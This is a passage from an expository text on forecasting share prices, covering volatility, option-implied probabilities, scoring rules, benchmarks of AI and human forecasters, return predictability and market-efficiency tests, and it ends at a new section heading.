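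Changing volatility is a bigger problem. The 18.8 per cent in the first table assumes that volatility stays at 2.1 per cent. In the GARCH example, volatility falls towards 1.2 per cent, and adding up the daily forecast variances gives a 30-day standard deviation of 10.6 per cent instead of 11.5. The lognormal formula then gives a 17 per cent chance of finishing above 110.

Scheduled news breaks the rule predictably. Suppose the company reports its earnings during the 30 days and its share price typically moves by 6 per cent on such days. The variance is then 29 × 1.5² + 6² = 101, against 67.5 without the announcement, and the chance of finishing above 110 rises from 11.5 to about 16 per cent. A report released the day after the deadline adds nothing to the variance. A forecaster can just as easily overestimate the chance by taking volatility from a month that included an earnings report.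 This gives the same 16 per cent for the next month, when no report is due and the chance should be 11.5 per cent.

### Reading a distribution from option prices

Option prices already imply a probability distribution for the share price, including the effect of the earnings date. A call option pays the amount by which the share price exceeds a fixed level, the strike, on a set date. Suppose calls expiring in 30 trading days cost 0.65 at a strike of 109 and 0.42 at a strike of 111, and interest is negligible. Buying the first and selling the second costs 0.23. The pair pays nothing if the share finishes below 109, 2 if it finishes above 111, and something in between otherwise. This is close to a bet that pays 2 if the share finishes above 110, so the price implies a probability of 0.23 / 2, or 11.5 per cent, that it will. Repeating this at every strike gives the whole distribution.

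A forecaster can also use an option's implied volatility, the volatility at which the standard option formula matches the option's market price, in the lognormal formula. Portnaya (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?*, did this for three questions on the prediction market Polymarket about whether Bitcoin would be above a given level at the end of August or September 2023. For the September question, the average Polymarket price was 40.4 cents on the dollar, while options on the exchange Binance implied a probability of 34.8 per cent. The gap averaged 6.3 percentage points across all three questions, and 11 points when Portnaya used options from another exchange, Deribit.

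Two markets can thus give noticeably different probabilities for nearly the same event, though three questions are far too few to show which market forecasts better. Part of the gap may also come from the method. Portnaya uses a single implied volatility for each question but notes that implied volatility for Bitcoin falls as the strike rises. That pattern makes the call at the higher strike cheaper, so the pair of options costs more and implies a higher probability. A more refined model should therefore narrow the gap, although Portnaya argues that it would widen it.

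Option prices give risk-neutral probabilities, which include a price for risk. If the share in the example has a real drift of 6 per cent a year, options priced with a volatility of 1.5 per cent still imply an 11.5 per cent chance that it finishes above 110 and a 10.7 per cent chance that it finishes below 90. The real chances are 13.3 per cent and 9.2 per cent.

Volatility also carries a premium. Option sellers lose most when markets become turbulent, which is usually a bad time to lose money, so they charge extra. Oleg Bondarenko reported in 2019 that the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by S&P 500 options, averaged about 19 per cent a year from 1990 to 2018, while realised volatility averaged about 15 per cent. The difference matters a great deal for distant thresholds. An index at 100 has a 6.9 per cent chance of finishing above 110 in 30 trading days at the higher volatility,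 and a 3.1 per cent chance at the lower one.

That comparison overstates the correction for this question, because the VIX gives a lot of weight to options that protect against falls, and these options are especially expensive. The premium is also an average, and in the autumn of 2008 realised volatility far exceeded what options had implied shortly before. Peter Carr and Liuren Wu found in 2009 that the premium varied widely between companies, so the index figures are a poor guide to single shares.

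### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 10 per cent probability happen about 10 per cent of the time. To measure this, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) sorts forecasts into ten equal-width bins and compares the average forecast in each bin with the frequency of the event. Equal-width bins work poorly for rare events because forecasts of 0.06 per cent and 6 per cent would fall in the same bin. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) uses bins that begin at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 per cent.

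Calibration alone is weak evidence of skill. Suppose half of a set of questions concern a calm share with a 5 per cent chance of passing its threshold, and the other half concern a volatile share with a 20 per cent chance. A forecaster who answers 12.5 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who answers 5 per cent for the calm share and 20 per cent for the volatile one.

The Brier score separates them. It is the average of (q − y)², where q is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, its expected value is

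p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q = p. Statisticians call a score with this property proper, because nobody can expect to improve it by misreporting a probability. In the example, the constant forecast has an expected score of 0.109 and the informed one 0.104.

A forecaster can get a low Brier score without distinguishing one question from another. Answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25, but answering 11.5 per cent to questions with that true probability scores 0.10. The useful measure is the skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's.

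Even a serious mistake about volatility takes a long time to show up in Brier scores. If the true chance is 19 per cent and a forecaster always says 11.5 per cent, the expected score is only 3.7 per cent worse than if they had said 19. Detecting the difference with a t-statistic of 2 requires about 440 independent questions.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For a forecast of 11.5 per cent, the score is 2.16 if the share finishes above 110 and 0.12 if it doesn't. The log score penalises misplaced confidence much more than the Brier score does, and it is infinite when an event forecast at zero happens. Some forecasting systems therefore avoid extremes. The AI agent in Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) cannot submit a forecast below 2 per cent, which is about nine times too high for the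 threshold of 130 in the simulation example.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges a whole distribution at once. It is the Brier score for every possible threshold, added up:

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ ( F(y) − 1{x ≤ y} )² dy,

where F(y) is the forecast probability that the price ends at or below y, x is the actual price, and the term in braces is 1 if x ≤ y and 0 otherwise. For a simulated distribution, it equals the average distance between the simulated prices and the actual one, minus half the average distance between two simulated prices. For a single-number forecast the second part vanishes and the CRPS is the absolute error. If prices are normal, putting the right spread around a flat forecast lowers the expected CRPS by 29 per cent. Published figures are not always comparable, because, as *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) points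 out, some studies report half the true value under the same name.

The CRPS is not very sensitive to errors in volatility. Forecasting volatility of 1.5 per cent when the true figure is 2.1 per cent raises the score by only 2.4 per cent. Small gains therefore deserve some attention, but they are hard to tell from luck. *Recurrent Barycenter Encoder* (2026) compares a new forecasting model with past return distributions, a GARCH model and other simple alternatives. One version of the model had a CRPS 1.2 per cent lower than the best alternative for Bitcoin and 1.8 per cent lower for the S&P 500, but the paper acknowledges that these gains may be sampling variation. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) tested simulated share returns against several rival simulations, and only independent normal returns scored significantly worse.

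### How people and AI models score

Large forecasting tournaments now compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the human forecasts date from 2024, and the results combine share prices with other data, such as economic series and Wikipedia statistics.

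ForecastBench's share questions ask whether a price will be higher on a later date than it is now. If the price has no drift, the right answer is close to 50 per cent at any ordinary level of volatility, so these questions reveal little about how well a forecaster judges volatility. Asking whether a share now at 100 will be above 110 would be a better test, because the probability depends much more on volatility.

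In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked questions that do depend on the spread. They showed 15 language models a share's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall below −1 standard deviation, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, or above 1. They also asked for the probability of every combination of these ranges. The sample covered 100 pairs of shares and dates from August to December 2025. Average Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216.

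Andrews and Sarkar report no baseline, but a normal distribution with a mean of zero can serve as one. It gives the four ranges probabilities of 16, 34, 34 and 16 per cent. If those probabilities are right, the baseline's expected score over the 14 events is 0.205, in the middle of the models' scores. If the outer ranges really have a probability of 12 per cent each, as heavier tails might produce, a forecaster who knew this would expect to score 0.195. A forecaster could therefore match the best model's score without being able to predict direction. Several of the models also had training data from after the test period, which could have improved their scores.

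The models' probabilities were also often inconsistent with one another. One model gave 40 per cent to a return between −1 and 0 and 38 per cent to one between 0 and 1, but 82 per cent to one between −1 and 1. Probabilities from a simulation cannot conflict in this way, because they are all counted from the same paths. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent, made the contradictions worse.

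*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that can look up prices and news before forecasting the returns of S&P 500 shares. Three leading models predicted gains in about 70 per cent of cases, though only 51 per cent of the shares rose. They got the direction right 78 to 82 per cent of the time, but the researchers had kept only cases in which the available evidence pointed towards what later happened. The result therefore doesn't show that the models can beat a no-change forecast. The scoring rule also gives no points to a forecast of zero.

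The researchers consider it a weakness that the models' predicted moves were typically only about 40 per cent as large as the actual ones. For ordinary shares, predictions of that relative size would be far too large. If returns can be predicted with an R² of 1 per cent, the best forecasts are about a tenth as large as the actual moves.

Human teams free to use any method have also struggled to beat a simple probability distribution. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) reports that teams' forecasts were either about as good as the equal-probability benchmark or significantly worse. Only three of the 163 teams beat the benchmark in all 12 months.

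Prediction markets supply another baseline, since a forecaster can simply repeat the traded price of a yes-or-no contract. *The Copier Line*, a forum post by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), compares 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices on questions drawn from prediction platforms. Most of the questions do not concern asset prices. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, while the entrants were shown a price ten days older. Still, about three quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard did no better than copying the older price.

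## Predictable returns and whether they show inefficiency

Using the current market price as a forecast works only if later price changes are unpredictable. In several well-documented cases, they are partly predictable. That counts against using the current price as the forecast, but it does not by itself show that the price was wrong.

### The variance-ratio test

If successive returns are uncorrelated, their variances add up, so two-week returns should have twice the variance of one-week returns. The variance ratio checks this for any number of periods q:

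VR(q) = Var(return over q periods) / (q × Var(return over one period)).

A random walk has a ratio of one. The ratio is above one if moves tend to continue and below one if they tend to reverse. Suppose weekly returns have a variance of 4 and each week's return has a correlation of 0.3 with the next. The two-week variance is then 4 + 4 + 2 × 0.3 × 4 = 10.4 instead of 8, and the ratio is 1.30. In general,

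VR(q) = 1 + 2 [ (1 − 1/q) ρ(1) + (1 − 2/q) ρ(2) + … + (1/q) ρ(q−1) ],

where ρ(k) is the correlation between returns k periods apart.

Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, developed a version of the variance ratio test that allows for changing volatility. Without this correction, the test could reject the random walk merely because volatile weeks cluster. The test detects only linear patterns, so Fama's coin example, in which the first two steps determine the third, would pass with a ratio of exactly one.

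Lo and MacKinlay studied 1,216 weekly returns on American shares, from September 1962 to December 1985. For an index that weighted every share equally, the two-week variance ratio was 1.30, which implies a weekly autocorrelation of about 0.30. If returns were uncorrelated and volatility were constant, the ratio's standard error would be about 0.03. An autocorrelation of 0.30 corresponds to an R² of 9 per cent, far above the usual figures for share returns. If the index beat its average return by 2 percentage points one week, a forecaster should have expected it to beat the average by 0.6 percentage points the next.

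The pattern was weaker over longer intervals. The ratio of eight-week to four-week variance was 1.15, and tests based on four-week returns generally did not reject the random walk. This fits the weak evidence earlier researchers found in monthly data.

### Small shares and stale prices

An equal-weighted index gives the smallest company as much influence as the largest. In an index weighted by market value, which large companies dominate, the evidence against the random walk was much weaker and came mainly from the first half of the period. Lo and MacKinlay also sorted the shares into fifths by company size and tested 625 shares individually.

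| Series | Weekly autocorrelation |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of companies, as a portfolio | 0.42 |
| Equal-weighted index | 0.30 |
| Largest fifth of companies, as a portfolio | 0.14 |
| Single shares, average | −0.03 |
| 100 smallest single shares, average | −0.06 |

Small companies' shares are highly predictable as a group but hardly at all individually. The autocovariance of a portfolio of 500 shares is an average of 250,000 covariances, each between one share's return and the return of the same or another share a week later. Only 500 of these pair a share with itself, so the portfolio's autocorrelation comes almost entirely from some shares' returns predicting those of others. In later work, Lo and MacKinlay found that large companies' shares tend to move first and small companies' shares follow.

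A single share's returns also contain a lot of noise specific to that share. If movements common to all shares have an autocorrelation of 0.3 but make up only a tenth of a share's variance, they give the share an autocorrelation of 0.03. The bounce between dealers' buying and selling prices can easily make that negative.

Stale prices could produce a similar pattern. If a small company's shares do not trade on Wednesday, the recorded closing price comes from an earlier trade, and Wednesday's news affects the index only when the shares trade again. Lo and MacKinlay modelled this by assuming that each share has a fixed chance of not trading on any given day. The index's recorded return is then a weighted average of true returns on that day and earlier days, and its daily autocorrelation equals the chance of not trading.

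If 10 per cent of shares go untraded each day, the weekly autocorrelation is only 0.021. If 50 per cent do, which Lo and MacKinlay call quite unrealistic, it is 0.17. By the same formula, about two thirds of all shares would have to go untraded each day to produce an autocorrelation of 0.30. Jacob Boudoukh, Matthew Richardson and Robert Whitelaw argued in 1994 that stale prices have a larger effect than this if some shares trade much less often than others. Even so, stale prices seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

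The difference matters less to someone forecasting the published index than to an investor. Stale prices make the index predictable, but an investor cannot buy on Wednesday at Monday's price.

### Momentum, reversal and value

Other patterns concern which shares will do better than the rest. Researchers rank shares by some characteristic, buy those at one end, sell short those at the other, and measure the difference in return. Narasimhan Jegadeesh did this for short-term reversal in 1990 and, with Sheridan Titman, for momentum in 1993. Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler studied long-term reversal in 1985, and in 1992 Fama and Kenneth French studied value shares, whose prices are low relative to figures in the company's accounts.

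| Effect | Shares bought (the opposite extreme is sold) | Held for | Difference in return | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Tenth with the highest returns over six months | Six months | About 1% a month | 1965–89 |
| Short-term reversal | Tenth with the lowest return last month | One month | About 2% a month | 1934–87 |
| Long-term reversal | 35 shares with the lowest returns over three years | Three years | About 25% in total | 1926–82 |
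| Value | Twentieth with the highest book value relative to price | One year | About 1.5% a month | 1963–90 |

These effects can coexist because they operate over different periods. Last month's winning stocks tend to fall back, winners over the past half-year tend to keep rising for some months, and winners over several years tend to underperform later.

Part of the one-month reversal comes from the same bounce between dealers' buying and selling prices. If dealers buy a share at 9.90 and sell it at 10.10, its recorded price can fall by 2 per cent with no change in their quotes. A strategy of buying shares after such falls will seem to profit when the recorded price returns to 10.10, but a real buyer would have had to pay 10.10 to begin with.

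Even the larger effects hardly change the forecast for a single share. If extreme past winners outperform extreme past losers by 1 per cent a month, the winners beat the average share by about half a per cent. For a share with a typical monthly volatility of 10 per cent, including this in the forecast reduces the squared error by only 0.25 per cent, and by less for shares near the middle of the ranking.

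Calendar patterns also appeared in this period. LeRoy reports that American shares earned an average of 3.5 per cent in January and 0.5 per cent in other months. This January effect nearly vanished in indices weighted by company value, so it probably came from small companies.

### One effect, two explanations

Any of these abnormal returns may reflect a wrong model of normal returns instead of inefficiency, which is known as the joint hypothesis problem. The value effect shows why return data alone do not resolve this problem.

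Suppose two companies each pay an average dividend of 10 a year, with no growth. Shares in the first trade at 125 and return 8 per cent a year. Shares in the second trade at 100, so they count as value shares, and return 10 per cent. One explanation is that the second company's shares are riskier because it does badly in recessions, so investors require a 10 per cent return to hold them, which gives a price of 10 / 0.10 = 100.

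The other explanation is that investors are mistaken. They require a return of 8 per cent from both companies, but they are too pessimistic about the second and expect dividends of only 8 a year. They therefore price it at 8 / 0.08, which is also 100. The dividends then average 10, so the return is 10 per cent. Until investors notice the mistake, both explanations give the same price and the same average return.

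The same returns will show inefficiency if a researcher sets the normal return at 8 per cent, but not at 10 per cent. Adding a "value factor" to the model of normal returns, as Fama and French did in 1993, removes most of the abnormal return on value shares. But the factor is itself the return on value shares minus the return on expensive shares, so adding it does not show that investors are being paid for risk.

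If the extra return on value shares is a reward for risk, they should do especially badly when money is scarce. If it comes from gloomy forecasts, much of it should arrive when companies report better earnings than investors expected. Rafael La Porta and colleagues found in 1997 that a significant part of the gap did arise around earnings announcements, which favours the forecast explanation. Seha Tinic and Richard West had already raised a more basic difficulty for the risk explanation in 1984. According to LeRoy, they found that riskier shares earned higher returns in January but not, on average, over the other eleven months. Investors presumably dislike risk all year, so a reward for bearing it should not be confined to January.

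### Do share prices move too much?

Economists can also test market efficiency by measuring how much prices vary. LeRoy and Richard Porter circulated the first such test in 1975, and Robert Shiller published a similar one in 1981.

Let P*(t) be the value at date t of the dividends that a share later turns out to pay, discounted at a constant rate. Investors cannot know P*(t) in advance, so a rational price is their forecast of it:

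P*(t) = P(t) + u(t).

The forecast error u(t) must be uncorrelated with the price, because otherwise investors could use the price to improve the forecast. The variances therefore add:

Var(P*) = Var(P) + Var(u) ≥ Var(P).

Suppose a claim will pay 80 or 120 with equal chances. If investors know nothing more, the price is always 100 and its variance is zero. If they see a signal that is right 75% of the time, the price moves to 90 or 110, with a variance of 100. With perfect foresight, the price is 80 or 120, with a variance of 400, and no rational price can vary more than that. If the price swung between 60 and 140, everyone who bought at 140 would be certain to lose money.

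Shiller compared American share prices since 1871 with the present value of later dividends. Prices were five to thirteen times as volatile as news about dividends could justify.

The early tests had serious statistical faults. Marjorie Flavin showed in 1983 that they were biased in small samples. P* changes slowly, so even a century of data contains only a few independent swings, and its measured variance is usually too low. Allan Kleidon objected in 1986 that the inequality applies across all the histories that might have followed from a given start, whereas researchers see only one. If dividends wander without returning to a trend, a rational price will normally look more jagged than P* on a chart of a single history.

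LeRoy describes later tests that avoid these faults, including one that compares growth rates. If dividend growth is random and investors know only past dividends, the price is a constant multiple of the current dividend, and returns vary about as much as dividend growth does. Better information should make returns less volatile, because investors learn of changes further ahead and discount them. At a discount rate of 4 per cent with no expected growth, a permanent 10 per cent rise in dividends adds about 10 per cent to the price if it takes effect at once, but only 8.2 per cent if it is five years away.

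The variance of dividend growth is therefore an upper limit on the variance of returns. In annual American data, the variance of returns exceeded this limit by a wide margin after the Second World War and by much less before it. According to LeRoy, the newer tests as a group still found excess volatility, though perhaps less than the first tests did.

Attempts to match prices with news support the same conclusion. In 1984 Richard Roll examined futures on frozen orange juice, because their price should depend mainly on one kind of news, the risk of a freeze in Florida. Cold weather raised the price but explained only a few per cent of its variation. LeRoy also describes a study of trading in 1968, when the New York Stock Exchange closed on Wednesdays to catch up with paperwork. Prices moved less between Tuesday and Thursday than over other two-day periods, although companies presumably produced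 as much news as usual. Trading itself seems to create some volatility, or at least to bring out information that would otherwise stay private.

### The reply that discount rates vary

Shiller's test assumes that investors always require the same return. If dividends grow at rate g and investors require a return ρ, a share is worth d / (ρ − g), where d is next year's dividend. With a dividend of 4, growth of 2 per cent and a required return of 6 per cent, the price is 100. If the required return rises permanently to 7 per cent, the price falls to 80 without any bad news about dividends. But a rise that lasts only one year lowers the price by about 1 per cent, so changes in the required return can explain large price swings only if they persist.

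Fama responded in 1991 that volatility tests show that expected returns vary, but not whether the variation is rational. This is another form of the joint hypothesis problem. Prices might fall in a recession because investors rationally require higher returns for bearing risk, or because they overestimate how long the recession will last. In both cases, low prices relative to dividends would be followed by high average returns.

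LeRoy wrote in 1990 that allowing for changes in real interest rates had not explained the excess volatility. Changes in the reward for risk are harder to rule out, because nobody observes them directly.

The crash of 19 October 1987, when American share prices fell by roughly 22 per cent, is the hardest case for the efficient-markets view. LeRoy found no economic news that day or over the preceding weekend that was even mildly unusual, and the recession that some investors feared did not follow. By contrast, Hong Kong shares fell by a similar proportion in June 1989 just after the Chinese government had suppressed the student protests, which obviously mattered to Hong Kong companies.

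In the formula above, a permanent rise in the required return from 6 to 7.1 per cent would cut the price by 22 per cent. Malkiel (2003), in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics*, argues that such a change is plausible. Long-term Treasury yields had risen from about 9 to almost 10.5 per cent in the two months before the crash, and political news in early October had made shares look riskier. These changes make lower prices reasonable, but they do not explain why most of the fall came on one Monday.

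*Explaining Asset Pricing Puzzles Associated with the 1987 Market Crash* presents a model in which sudden falls can be rational. The economy has rare jumps in expected growth and uncertainty, and investors don't know how often they occur. When one occurs, investors conclude that more are likely, so share prices crash even though consumption barely changes. The model also explains why options that protect against large falls became permanently more expensive relative to other options after the crash. But it assumes that a jump occurred on the day of the crash, and LeRoy's difficulty was that nobody could identify one.

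### How far a probability should move

Event contracts allow a cleaner test, because the final payoff is known to be either 0 or 1. Suppose a contract pays 1 if an event happens, and its price π(t) is the market's probability. If the probability is a martingale, the expected squared change over one period is

E[(π(t+1) − π(t))² | I(t)] = E[π(t+1)² | I(t)] − π(t)².

Adding these up over the contract's life cancels all the terms in the middle. The sum is the expected square of the final probability minus the square of the starting probability p. The final probability is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and its mean is p. The expected total squared movement is therefore

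p − p² = p(1 − p).

However the news arrives, the total movement (the sum of squared changes) of a probability that ends at 0 or 1 should average the starting probability times one minus that probability. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, illustrate this with the chance that two coin flips both land heads. The probability starts at 1/4, and total movement is 5/16 if the first flip is heads and 1/16 if it is tails. The average is 3/16, which equals 1/4 × 3/4.

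Suppose instead that a contract starts at 50 cents, moves by 5 cents a day for 60 days and ends up back at 50. Its squared movement is 60 × 0.05² = 0.15, and its expected remaining movement is 0.25, for a total of 0.40 instead of the 0.25 expected at the start. One such contract is weak evidence against rational updating, since Augenblick and Rabin show that total movement must exceed about 2.7 to reject it from a single contract that starts at 50 cents. A large collection of contracts gives a much more powerful test.

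Excess movement also has a simple meaning for a forecaster. Over one period its expected value is

(2π(t) − 1) (π(t) − E[π(t+1) | I(t)]),

which is positive when probabilities above one half tend to fall and those below one half tend to rise. A forecaster who finds excess movement should therefore shade the current probability towards 50 per cent.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of probabilities. A ratio of one is what rational updating would produce on average.

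| Source of the probabilities | Events | Actual movement relative to expected |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 people forecasting world events, 2011–14 | 291 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, an algorithm for baseball games, 2006–10 | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Prices on the betting exchange Betfair, 2006–14 | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The human forecasters changed their minds too much, and those who did so in the first half of the year tended to do so again in the second. The Betfair figure falls to 1.01 when very small trades are excluded, so the average market price was close to a martingale.

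That average combines two errors that partly cancel. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that prices for about 260,000 sporting events moved too much early in a game, when each piece of news reveals little, and too little near the end. They argue that people usually know whether news is good or bad but misjudge how much it matters, so they treat all news as moderately important. In an experiment, 500 basketball fans gave first-quarter baskets about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter baskets less than two thirds of it.

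They found the same pattern in options on the S&P 500. Months before an option expired, the market's implied probabilities moved back and forth with little gain in certainty. In the last two weeks, these probabilities moved no more than they should have, and sometimes less.

### Whether attitudes to risk can explain the movement

The risk-neutral probabilities in option prices can move too much even if investors make no mistakes. Augenblick and Lazarus (2023), in *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*, worked out how much extra movement risk aversion could explain. They compared pairs of neighbouring outcomes, such as a market return between 0 and 5 per cent and one between 5 and 10 per cent. Let φ be the value investors place on an extra dollar if the lower return occurs, relative to its value if the higher return occurs. If q is the starting risk-neutral probability of the lower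 return, given that one of the two occurs, the expected total movement can exceed q(1 − q) by at most

q ( q − q / (φ + (1 − φ) q) ).

When q is 0.5, the extra movement is zero if φ is 1, because investors then don't mind risk. If φ is 3, the extra movement can reach 0.125, which raises the limit on total movement from 0.25 to 0.375. But a φ of 3 between market returns only five percentage points apart implies a relative risk aversion of about 40, far above the single-digit values that economists usually assume.

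Augenblick and Lazarus used S&P 500 options from 1996 to 2018 and removed an estimate of the noise in recorded prices. The implied probabilities still moved so much that only extreme risk aversion could explain the movement, and under a tighter version of the limit, often no level of risk aversion could. The movement was related to measures of overreaction but not detectably to changes in the price of risk. An updated version, *Excess Movement in Option-Implied Beliefs* (Augenblick and Lazarus, 2025), reaches the same conclusion.

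This answers much of Fama's reply, because the test allows interest rates and the amount of risk to change freely. It assumes, however, that φ is stable over the life of an option. In simulations, rational changes in φ added very little movement, so changing attitudes to risk could explain the result only if they swung back and forth predictably, which would be hard to call rational. The test covers movements over weeks and months, so it is weaker evidence about the swings over years that Shiller studied.

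### What happened after publication

Returns after a pattern is published can also help separate risk from mistakes. For the value share priced at 100, publishing a study would leave the price unchanged if investors already required a 10 per cent return for the risk. If they had underestimated the company's dividends, readers of the study would buy until the price reached 125, after which the return would be 8 per cent. If the pattern was only luck, it should disappear as soon as the researchers' sample ends, before the study is published.

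In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) tested 97 predictors of which shares would do best, taken from 80 studies. For each predictor, they bought the most promising fifth of shares and sold the least promising fifth short. The average return was 0.58 per cent a month in the original samples, 0.40 per cent between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.26 per cent after publication. Relative to each predictor's own return in the original sample, they estimated declines of 26 per cent before publication and 58 per cent after it.

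Luck and selective reporting can therefore explain at most about a quarter of the original returns, and publication seems to account for the further 32-percentage-point drop. McLean and Pontiff also found that returns fell more for shares that were cheap to trade, and that short selling increased for shares predicted to do poorly. Both findings suggest that traders read the research and acted on it. But the returns did not vanish, so part of the average effect could still be a reward for risk, or mispricing that is costly to correct.

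Some predictors differ from the average. McLean and Pontiff cite a follow-up to Jegadeesh and Titman's 1993 paper, in which the same two authors found that momentum returns had risen since the paper came out. By contrast, William Schwert found that funds based on the size and value effects had failed to earn abnormal returns since those effects became known.

*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2023) argues that few of these predictors are false, despite the earlier warnings about searching many models. Chen and Zimmermann reproduced 207 published predictors, and 74 of them had a t-statistic above 4. Chance alone would produce a t-statistic that large about once in 16,000 attempts, so finding 74 by chance would have taken more than a million failed attempts. They estimate that publication bias accounts for 10 to 15 per cent of the original returns and that fewer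 than 10 per cent of the predictors are false.

If that is right, most of the later decline was a real change in how the shares behaved. It also means a forecaster can rely less on the original figures, since an effect that was real in 1985 may be much smaller now.

### What is left for an investor

In *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, Chen and Velikov (2023) calculated what investors could have earned from 204 such patterns, which economists call anomalies because standard models of risk do not explain them. They counted half the gap between buying and selling prices as the cost of each trade, and used strategies that avoided needless trades.

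| Average return on 204 anomalies | Per cent a month |
|---|---|
| Original samples, before trading costs | 0.68 |
| Original samples, after costs | 0.44 |
| After publication, after costs | 0.09 |
| After publication and after 2005, after costs | 0.04 |

Publication reduced profits so much because costs did not shrink with returns. Halving the return of 0.68 gives 0.34, and subtracting the original cost of 0.24 leaves only 0.10. Short-selling fees, which the table omits, would probably eliminate the remaining 0.04.

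Picking the best anomalies helped little. Even the top tenth had expected returns of only about 0.10 per cent a month after an adjustment for luck. The best method of combining many anomalies earned around 0.20 per cent a month, compared with about 1.8 per cent before 2006. Chen and Velikov do not rule out profits, and they cite a more flexible model that earned 2.1 per cent a month after costs from 1991 to 2014. That model traded the shares of very small companies, and its sample included many years before 2006.

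Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, add a difficulty that arises even without trading costs. An investor who reads about an anomaly has to decide how much to put into it. Suppose it earns an average return a and has a variance σ², and that it is unrelated to the investor's other holdings. For an investor with risk aversion γ, holding an amount w is worth

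w a − γ w² σ² / 2.

The best holding is a / (γσ²). If the investor bases the holding on the published return and the true return has since halved, the holding is twice the best one. Its value to the investor is then zero, because the risk cancels the benefit of the average profit.

Gonçalves and colleagues studied 177 anomalies up to 2023. Measured with hindsight, the average anomaly still had a clearly significant abnormal return after publication. When they chose the holdings using only data from before publication, the average abnormal return was close to zero, with a t-statistic of 0.4. Allowing for an expected decline did not change this much, so ordinary uncertainty about each anomaly's return must also contribute. Investors who combined many anomalies cautiously could still have done well before costs.

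These results support much of Malkiel's defence of efficient markets, which was mainly about what investors can earn. Malkiel accepted that markets sometimes misprice shares badly, as in the internet boom of the late 1990s. But most professional fund managers earn less than an index fund, and Malkiel expected any dependable pattern to fade once people knew about it. The defence is much weaker as a claim that prices are right. A share can trade far from its present value for years without offering anyone a reliable profit, and the evidence of excess movement in option prices remains even if no one can trade on it.

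A forecaster pays no trading costs but still gains very little from such patterns. McLean and Pontiff's average return after publication implies that shares in the most promising fifth earn about 0.13 per cent a month more than shares in the middle of the ranking. For a share with a monthly volatility of 10 per cent, including this difference in the forecast would reduce the squared error by less than one part in five thousand.

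## Where competition cannot make prices martingales

The profits left in well-known share patterns are small but should not be exactly zero, because nobody would do the work of finding mispriced assets without a reward. Other obstacles leave larger mispricings. Traders may run out of borrowed money before a price corrects, or find no way to bet against an overpriced share. And for some series, such as hourly electricity prices, there is no asset that anyone can cheaply hold from one date to the next.

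### Why some reward for research must remain

In 1980 Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that prices cannot reveal everything if information is costly. Their model has a safe asset and a risky one that will pay

u = θ + ε.

Any trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. The traders are alike, dislike risk, and are each too small to move the price. Those who don't pay can still learn something about θ from the price, because informed traders buy more when θ is high and push the price up. But the supply of the asset also varies at random, and the uninformed traders cannot see it, so they cannot be sure whether a high price reflects a high θ or a small supply.

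Let λ be the fraction of traders who pay, a their risk aversion, σ² the variance of ε, and x the supply per trader. Observing the price is then equivalent to observing

w = θ − (aσ²/λ)(x − E[x]).

The second term is noise, and it shrinks as more traders become informed. Information is then worth less, because the price gives more of it away. Traders keep buying information until those who pay are no better off than those who don't, which happens when

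Var(u | price) / Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac).

The left side is the ratio of uninformed traders' uncertainty to informed traders' uncertainty. If information costs anything, this ratio is above one, so the price never reveals all of θ.

For example, let θ and ε each have a variance of 1, with a = 1 and c = 0.048, which makes the right side 1.1. Informed traders face a variance of 1 and uninformed traders 1.1, so the price reveals 90 per cent of the variance of θ. If supply has a standard deviation of 0.1, 30 per cent of traders pay for information. Doubling the standard deviation raises that share to 60 per cent, but the price still reveals 90 per cent of the variance because the additional informed traders exactly offset the extra noise. Halving the cost of information raises the proportion of variance revealed to about 95 per cent.

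Without noise, the model has no equilibrium. If any traders paid for θ, the price would reveal it to everyone, so each of them would do better to stop paying. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing about θ, and a single trader could gain by paying.

The exact offset depends on the model's normal distributions and form of risk aversion, and Grossman and Stiglitz could not prove their conjectures in general. The argument sets no minimum for the reward, which could be tiny for a share that thousands of analysts follow. In the example, paying for θ reduces a forecaster's squared error by 9 per cent compared with the best forecast based on the price alone. Noguer i Alonso concludes that prices can be efficient only if someone can predict them well enough to cover the cost of research.

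### Being right but running out of money

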